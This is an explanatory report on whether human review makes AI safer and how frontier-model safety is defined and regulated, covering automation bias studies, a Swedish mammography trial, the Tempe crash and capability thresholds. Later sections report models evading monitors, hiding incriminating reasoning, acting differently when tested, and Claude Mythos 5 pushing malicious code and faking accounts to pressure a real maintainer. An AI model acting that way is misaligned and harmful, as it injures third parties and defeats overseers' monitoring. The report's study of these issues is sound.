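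Formal authority is of little use to a reviewer who doesn't have time to exercise it. An official with 240 cases in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. If a proper check takes fifteen minutes, the official can check only 32 cases and will have to approve the rest without one. The city then has to hire more officials, narrow the software's role or admit that it isn't reviewing most cases.

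Review before the decision can also do harm, because a family that needs money for food can't wait three weeks for it. The city could pay clear cases provisionally and check them later, while an official examines every proposed refusal before it takes effect. Having to return an overpayment can be painful, but a family wrongly refused could lose its home. Paying before review goes against AESIA's advice to validate every award, so the city would need stronger evidence that the software rarely errs in those cases. Officials should also be able to clear a fraud flag quickly, since the harm may begin with the flag.

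A delivery van is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, or about 14 metres a second, when a child steps out 20 metres ahead. If the automatic emergency brake reacts in 0.2 seconds and slows the van by 8 metres per second every second, the van stops after about 15 metres. If the driver has to confirm the braking first, and takes 1.5 seconds to do so, the van needs 21 metres before it even starts to slow down, so it hits the child at full speed.

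The driver still needs some power over the automatic brake, because braking hard for a shadow on a motorway can cause a rear-end crash. UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in cars and small vans, requires that the driver be able to interrupt the braking, for example by pressing the accelerator to the floor. But the driver may not react in time to prevent the crash, so under the expert group's rule the brake needs far more testing than the benefits software, covering both unnecessary stops and missed ones.

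Monitoring the whole fleet can reveal faults that individual drivers would hardly notice. Suppose the brake stops a van for no apparent reason once in 100,000 kilometres, and a company runs 1,000 vans that each cover 100 kilometres a day. Each driver will experience this about once in 1,000 working days and may put it down to bad luck. An engineer at headquarters will see about one case a day and can find out what made the vans brake.

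## Does human review make AI systems safer?

A reviewer with enough time and authority can still make a system's results worse, because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 claims for family aid and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, which is 200 errors. An official reviews every decision and corrects 60 per cent of the errors, or 120, but also wrongly overturns 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions, or 98. That leaves 178 errors, or 1.78 per cent, which is only 22 fewer than before the review.

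If the official catches 40 per cent of the errors, 120 remain and the review adds the same 98 new ones. The final error rate is 2.18 per cent, compared with 2 per cent without review.

If an AI has an error rate of e, and a reviewer catches a share c of its errors but wrongly overturns a share f of its correct outputs, the final error rate is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f. Review therefore reduces errors only if c is greater than f(1 − e)/e. This break-even catch rate is 49 per cent in the example, and it rises steeply as the AI's error rate falls.

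| AI's error rate | Catch rate needed to break even, if the reviewer wrongly overturns 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 2% | 49% |
| 1% | 99% |
| 0.5% | Impossible |

In the last row, even a reviewer who caught every error would roughly double the error rate, from 0.5 to almost 1 per cent.

The formula counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as spoiling a correct decision, the break-even catch rate in the example falls from 49 to 4.9 per cent. In cancer screening, for example, missing a tumour is much worse than calling a healthy woman back for another scan. Review can therefore be worthwhile even when it increases the number of errors, provided it removes the worst ones.

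### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias lowers the share of errors that reviewers catch. Wang, Ding and colleagues measured this bias in 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023). Each clinician checked the same 200 cases twice for a torn knee ligament, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. Their average accuracy was 87.2 per cent without the AI and 96.4 per cent with it.

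Clinicians still made 290 mistakes in the 8,000 readings with AI help. In 132 of these, the AI was wrong and the clinician had diagnosed the same case correctly without it. Wang and colleagues attributed these 132 mistakes to automation bias. Such cases made up 45.5 per cent of the mistakes with AI help, but only 1.7 per cent of all readings. AI help also corrected 833 readings that clinicians had got wrong without it.

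In the study's breakdown of results, the AI was wrong in about 9.1 per cent of readings, and the clinicians reached the right diagnosis in about 67 per cent of those, which is the catch rate. They wrongly rejected about 0.7 per cent of the AI's correct diagnoses. By the formula, the final error rate is about 3.6 per cent, well below the AI's own. Review therefore removed more than half of the AI's errors in the same experiment from which critics of human review often cite the 45.5 per cent. Automation bias made review less effective. In the cases the AI got wrong, the clinicians were right 77 per cent of the time without its help and 67 per cent with it.

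The test conditions were favourable for catching the AI's mistakes. Beforehand, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of such mistakes and warned them not to rely on the AI completely, and the AI displayed how confident it was in each diagnosis. When the researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, none thought that the AI had misled them, which is a problem for any rule that relies on reviewers to notice their own bias.

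*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists did far worse. They rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
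|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group would fall short of the 49 per cent the aid official needs. The test was harsh, though, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made 30 per cent of the later ones wrong. A hospital would probably notice if a real product failed that often.

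Explaining the AI's reasoning to reviewers did little to help them catch its errors in a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When the model also explained its predictions, accuracy still fell by about nine points. Accuracy rose by more than four points when a normal model explained its predictions, so clinicians could use good advice but had trouble recognising when advice was bad.

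Training doesn't solve the problem either. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored about 73 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for the others, although they were free to ignore the advice. A language model's fluent, assured style may make people more likely to accept wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls that plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

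Most of these experiments contain many more errors than a good system would make, and people tend to miss rare things. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools, a task similar to checking luggage at an airport. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. As an AI improves, a reviewer has to catch a larger share of its errors to be useful, but will probably catch a smaller share because the errors are rarer. Bauer likewise argues that people become less able to oversee a system when it works well.

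### When people and AI do worse together

Measuring what a reviewer adds requires comparing the AI's performance with and without the reviewer. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this comparison in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

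The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on classifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Someone who knows birds can tell when the AI has probably made a mistake, but someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one is mostly guessing when they overrule it.

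These experiments are old by the standards of AI, and newer models outperform people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, adding a reviewer to a strong model will often lower its average accuracy. But a system can be less accurate on average and still be safer. A reviewer who makes a few routine decisions worse may still be worth having if they stop an occasional absurd one that could ruin somebody's life.

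Another approach is to show reviewers the AI's advice only when it is likely to help. Wang and colleagues found that, for a range of uncertain AI outputs, clinicians did better without seeing the AI's diagnosis. They estimated that hiding the advice when it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them would cut automation bias by 41.7 per cent. A 2026 simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*, supports hiding poor predictions when people are better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the simulated teams performed best if they saw all its predictions.

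Both results come from calculations that did not test how real reviewers behave when advice is missing. Reviewers might take more care, or they might assume that no advice means no problem. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* examined reviews of the research and found that they generally recommended other remedies, such as training and explainability, without assessing how well these work.

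### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that hospitals can match human review to risk comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, either one or two radiologists read each mammogram, depending on the score an AI gave it. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the method.

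The AI gave each woman's examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. In earlier studies of the same AI, 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers found by screening were in examinations that scored 10, so the trial assigned a second radiologist to the examinations most likely to show cancer.

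For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists first read the images without the marks. They could see the risk score throughout. In the riskiest 1 per cent of cases, they had instructions to call the woman back unless the alarm was obviously false.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found, the false alarms and the workload. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports the cancers that doctors diagnosed later, between screenings.

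| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported reading found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44 per cent fewer readings. Most of the reduction in readings follows from the rule for how many readers each examination gets. If a tenth of examinations need two readers and the rest need one, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of two.

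The main test of safety was the rate of cancers found between screenings, since these include tumours that the radiologists missed and tend to be more aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that this rate was 12 per cent lower with AI. The margin of error runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the difference could be due to chance, but the range excludes the increase of more than 20 per cent that the researchers had set out to rule out.

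Screening with AI also caught a larger share of the cancers diagnosed during the trial than standard screening did (80.5 per cent compared with 73.8 per cent). The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found between screenings. Standard screening might have found some of the other 65 a round or two later, when they were larger. Others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive cancers, and the trial found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is encouraging. The trial did not measure whether screening with AI reduced deaths.

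The trial also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. It compared two ways of using radiologists and found that hospitals could safely cut the second reading for nine women in ten. All the readings took place at one unit, with one make of scanner and one AI system. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, so a hospital with less experienced staff might get worse results.

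The same idea could help the aid office. Suppose the AI's confidence scores let the office pick out the riskiest tenth of its 10,000 claims, and these 1,000 claims contain 160 of the 200 errors. An official who catches 40 per cent of errors would correct 64 of them and spoil about eight correct decisions, so the total would fall to about 144 errors. If the same official reviewed every claim, the total would rise to 218. This benefit depends on the scores identifying the risky claims.

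### The fatal crash in Tempe

A radiologist can look at a scan for as long as needed, but a person supervising a self-driving car may have to watch for hours and then react within seconds. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds.

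| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Approaches at about 45 miles an hour | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Calculates that a crash is imminent but does not brake hard | Still looking down |
| About 1 second | Continues towards the woman | Looks up |
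| 0.02 seconds | Continues towards the woman | Starts to steer left |
| Impact | Hits the woman at 39 miles an hour | |

The software later classified the woman as an unknown object and as a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it never predicted her path correctly. Uber had designed the car to rely on the operator instead of braking hard when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it. Uber's setup also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber had removed the automatic safeguards that might have made up for a distracted operator.

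The operator had a clear view of the woman for the whole 5.6 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Records showed that the operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also called long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people watch a machine less carefully because it usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

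Uber had made this more likely. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Even so, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, so Uber had good reason to know that operators were getting distracted. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash.

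When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time, left Volvo's emergency braking on and limited the cars to 25 miles an hour. The braking system could react even if no one noticed the danger, and the lower speed gave the operator more time to respond.

Watching television was a serious breach of the operator's duty, and better design wouldn't excuse it. But a company that employs hundreds of people to watch for rare emergencies should expect some of them to stop paying attention. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

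### Ben Green's critique of oversight rules

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that rules on human oversight encourage this way of assigning blame. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies on how governments use algorithms. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, some require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

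Green first objects that the evidence doesn't support the policies' main assumption, that people can do this job. He and Yiling Chen had tested this assumption in a 2019 experiment in which volunteers estimated whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or commit another crime before trial. Volunteers who saw a computer's risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. They also responded to the scores differently depending on the defendant's race.

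He also argues that weak oversight is worse than useless because it makes flawed systems look acceptable. Suppose a city wants software that flags benefit fraud, and a third of its flags are wrong. The city would never let the software stop payments by itself, but might agree if a caseworker had to approve each decision. If caseworkers then approve nearly everything, families suffer almost as much as they would without the check. The city can still say that a person made each decision, while the seller can say that its software only gave advice.

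Green would therefore require an agency, before it adopts a system, to show that using an algorithm for the decision is appropriate and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only if the public approved.

Gaube and colleagues agree that poor oversight can create an illusion of control, but they think organisations can design better oversight. They distinguish between taking over when an AI reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and working with it to get a better result than either could alone. These tasks need different skills, so evidence that people fail at one doesn't prove that they will fail at another. Uber's operator, for example, had to take over within seconds, while an aid official needs to recognise a bad decision in a file.

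The mammography trial also counts against a sweeping version of Green's argument. Radiologists who worked with an AI found more cancers in routine care. But radiologists train for years and eventually learn from biopsies and cancer registers whether they were right, whereas a caseworker who approves a wrong refusal may never hear about it. The Swedish researchers also tested their method before recommending it for wider use, much as Green asks governments to do.

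Green accepts that better design may improve human oversight, so he and its defenders disagree mostly about who has to prove what, and when. Many of the policies he criticises let an agency use an algorithm once it has appointed a reviewer, but he wants evidence about the reviewer first. The experiments support him on this, because the share of errors that reviewers catch varies too widely for anyone to safely assume a particular rate.

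His argument about blame is weaker against human review itself, since lawmakers can require review and still hold the company responsible, as the EU does with makers of defective products. Review also has a purpose that error rates don't measure. A family that loses its aid may want someone to listen to its side, even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

Public approval has drawbacks. A town council may lack the expertise to judge an algorithm, and voters may support a harsh fraud detector because they don't expect it to flag them. Requiring approval for every minor tool would also take time that councillors should spend on dangerous ones. Green's proposal is most convincing for systems that can take away someone's income or freedom, because delaying such a system by a few months does less damage than running a bad one for years.

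### When review helps

*Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, argues that clinicians can't supervise an AI if they lack the knowledge, authority, time, information or independence to challenge it. The experiments and accidents give some idea of what these conditions mean in practice.

Reviewers need time to examine a case and then act, but a fast review isn't necessarily careless. In the knee study, clinicians outside sports medicine cut their average reading time from 16.1 to 8.9 seconds with the AI, and their accuracy rose from 79 to 95.5 per cent. The specialists' reading times hardly changed. The danger comes when a manager sees the faster times and doubles the caseload, leaving no time for the unusual cases in which the AI is wrong. Green told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes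 practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

Reviewers need independent information because they can't discover what an AI's summary of a file left out if the summary is all they see. It also helps if reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's. The Swedish radiologists read each image before they saw the AI's marks, and an aid official could note a provisional decision before opening the software's proposal. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs like these, which make people think before they accept an AI's advice, reduced overreliance. The participants liked the most effective designs least, so an office that adopts one should expect complaints.

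Reviewers also need the authority to disagree without being penalised. If an official has to write a two-page justification for every override but can approve a decision with one click, the office is discouraging disagreement. The number of overrides isn't enough to judge whether an official uses this authority well. In the example at the start of this section, the official who catches 60 per cent of errors overturns 218 decisions, 120 of which were wrong. The one who catches 40 per cent overturns 178, 80 of which were wrong. Each also overturns 98 correct decisions, so the first official reduces the total number of errors and the second increases it.

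An office can tell these officials apart only by establishing the right answer in a sample of cases. It needs about 80 known errors to distinguish a catch rate of 60 per cent from the break-even rate of 49 per cent with reasonable confidence. At an error rate of 2 per cent, it would have to recheck around 4,000 decisions to find them. Measuring the catch rate with planted errors, as in AESIA's forced-error mode, takes less work. The office also has to check how often reviewers overturn correct decisions, because an official who rejected everything would get full marks on a test made up only of errors.

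The Swedish researchers planned such a check in advance. After 80,000 women had joined the trial, they tested whether AI-supported reading was finding more than three cancers per 1,000 women, the lowest rate they considered safe. It was finding 6.1, so they continued. An aid office could likewise set a minimum catch rate before it starts. If its officials fall below that rate, it could limit their review to the claims with the lowest AI confidence scores and assign the rest of their time to appeals, where families can point out the software's errors.

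## How is safety defined for AI models without a fixed purpose?

An aid office can count the errors its officials miss because people know what its software is for and what a wrong award looks like. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many systems. The same model may help one customer write a wedding speech and repair another's web server. The usual definition of safety requires a single set of expected conditions, which a general-purpose model doesn't have.

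### A chat assistant and an agent

Habli calls the problem under-specificity, a gap between what people want an AI system for and the specifications its developers work from. The gap is wide for large language models, whose developers often deliberately avoid stating a purpose because they want the model to work anywhere. This makes it harder for them to build in limits for a particular use or to gather evidence about that use before release, when such work is most effective. The companies that deploy the model know how it will be used, but Habli notes that they often lack the access to the model and its training data needed to estimate the likelihood of harm.

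Suppose a developer offers one model both as a chat assistant and as an agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions with little supervision.

| | Chat assistant | Agent with network access |
|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | Text on a screen | Commands that change files, accounts and other computers |
| Who acts on it | The user, who can check it first | The agent, often over hundreds of steps |
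| Who can get hurt | Mainly the user and people the user deals with | Also strangers whose computers the agent can reach |
| What limits the harm | The user's judgement and the model's refusals | Permissions, network controls and monitoring that can stop a task |

Wrong advice about a server setting does no damage until a person follows it, but an agent may apply the same wrong setting to 500 servers before anyone checks it. The deployer chooses the agent's tools and can add new ones long after the developer has finished testing.

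Test results from one office may not hold even in another office. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver goods in person. Months later, an improved version with a second agent as its "CEO" did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

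Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act rests on assumptions that do not hold for AI agents: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that providers and deployers have separate roles. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not all fall into its high-risk class, which depends on intended use.

### From uses to abilities

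Since developers can't list every use of a model, they look at the worst things it could do and strengthen its safeguards accordingly. Anthropic took the idea from biology laboratories, whose safety levels depend on the germs they handle. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards.

A developer starts by deciding which abilities are dangerous and setting thresholds for them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical threshold if it could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates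 risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company keeps a separate list of risks it can't yet measure well, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately do badly in tests.

The developer then evaluates the model, often with its safeguards off and good tools available to it, to find out the most it can do. If the model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must not release it until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leaders decide.

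Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons or to automate AI research. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to stop training or releasing a model if its safeguards fell short. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a weaker commitment, and separated what it will do alone from what it thinks all developers should do. It now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. This may be true, but it makes the policy's strictness depend partly on Anthropic's rivals.

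The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, explains how providers can meet these duties. The code's safety and security chapter requires providers to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.

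For each risk, providers normally define tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must leave a safety margin in case their tests understate the model's abilities, and may continue development or release the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Providers that refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, must still meet the Act's duties in some other way. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

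| | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic's policy | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds? | OpenAI | Anthropic | The provider, for risks that the code names |
| Who decides whether to release? | OpenAI's leaders | Anthropic's leaders | The provider, though the Commission can intervene |
| What probability of catastrophe is acceptable? | No figure | No figure | No figure |

### The laws in California and New York

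California has made some of these promises enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers who use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with yearly revenue above $500m must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

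Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1m for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", wording close to the OECD's principle. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. It will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

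Neither law limits how dangerous a model may be. A developer complies if it publishes its thresholds and follows them, even if they are lax. Cautious companies have a reason to promise less, because a developer with strict thresholds breaks the law if it fails to meet one.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" models

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, its highest level for cyberattacks. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

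OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could no longer rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. The company restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and monitored all its work as an agent. It also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new rules.

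*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI then tested Astra further. The model got a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws, but it might have seen some of them in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently, and Astra did much better on it than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Security experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical.

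OpenAI released Astra two days later. The rating required safeguards against criminal use of the model and against harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests, added filters that check for misuse across several conversations, and at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. When Astra uses tools, automated monitors check its reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The company had also held back some large training runs while it improved their security.

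Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and the filters and account checks should stop some that the model doesn't refuse, but the calculation shows why OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals alone.

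The monitors can also miss misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when told to do so while sabotaging a task. OpenAI stresses that it gave the model these instructions, and that Astra otherwise respects security restrictions better than Sol did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

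Halving the number is an improvement, but a widely used agent needs a very low rate of serious misbehaviour. Even if Astra had received no flags, the 3/n rule could only show that its rate was below about 1 in 18,000. If customers ran ten million similar tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 18,000 would mean more than 500 cases among them.

Outside testers broadly support the rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, got a stronger result. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

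| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from Constantin (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* also reports that AISI thinks they support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. If a model's true success rate were below about 78 per cent, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding all 12 times. But the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI also switched off the cyber safeguards that customers' versions have. The test is good evidence of what the models can do, but it can't show how often someone using the public version would succeed.

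The case also shows a timing problem in OpenAI's rule. The company must have safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model, but it learned that Astra might be Critical by testing a model it had already trained, so the stricter controls came after the dangerous ability. To have them ready in time, a developer has to forecast its next model's abilities and act before tests confirm them.

### The test that reached real people

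Testing a dangerous model can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, AISI asked seven models to retrieve a protected piece of data from simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave the models open internet access so they could download tools and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

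In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped all runs within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented it.

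In some runs, an error in the test's instructions made the task look impossible within the rules. But a model also went beyond the test in runs where it had the instructions it needed, so the error doesn't fully explain what happened.

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as part of the simulation, and AISI's researchers wanted to know whether this mistake had caused the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation offline in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

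When asked directly about the same situation as a chat assistant, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it did the opposite as an agent. Five of the six other models in this experiment often showed the same inconsistency, so a developer can't establish that an agent is safe by asking the model what it would do.

Anthropic accepted much of the criticism. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that the model went beyond the test in nine runs, and *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment". Anthropic also reported that newer models started the same attack far less often. Järviniemi and colleagues think part of this improvement could come from models behaving differently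 when they recognise a test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three of these incidents in its first search, which covered about 141,000 records, and the fourth later, in records that the search had missed.

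Anthropic's testers were wrong about the conditions, whereas AISI knew its models had internet access but expected them to use it only to download tools. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier models and says it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The EU's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse doesn't fit the AISI case well, because nobody had misused Mythos 5 or asked it to leave its task. A provider would have to treat an agent leaving its task as a risk of intended use.

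AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. The institute now requires testers to justify internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. Companies that use agents could follow the same rule by restricting which computers an agent can reach, since they may not be able to predict everything it will try.

### Developers as judges of their own models

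Developers choose their own thresholds and lose money when a model reaches one. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability, arguing that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. But the EU code lists harmful manipulation as one of its four risks, so OpenAI now has to assess in Europe a risk that its own framework leaves out.

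Companies can also change their safety rules when the rules become inconvenient. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework now that its models are approaching or reaching the highest thresholds. OpenAI may have learned things that justify the changes, but outsiders will find it hard to tell justified changes from ones that merely suit the company.

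In the companies' defence, their engineers know the models best, and regulators would have struggled in 2023 to write sensible thresholds for abilities that didn't yet exist. Published thresholds also let outsiders check a company's conduct. OpenAI gave its model the most serious rating and delayed parts of its work as a result. A company that cared only about sales would probably not have done this. Still, OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that the model might be Critical, and nobody outside the company had to approve the release.

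### Ability and risk

The risk from a model depends on its dangerous abilities, but also on how many people try to misuse it, how often the safeguards stop them, and how much damage they do if they succeed. A very capable model behind good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anybody can download and modify. Dangerous abilities can also help defenders find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them.

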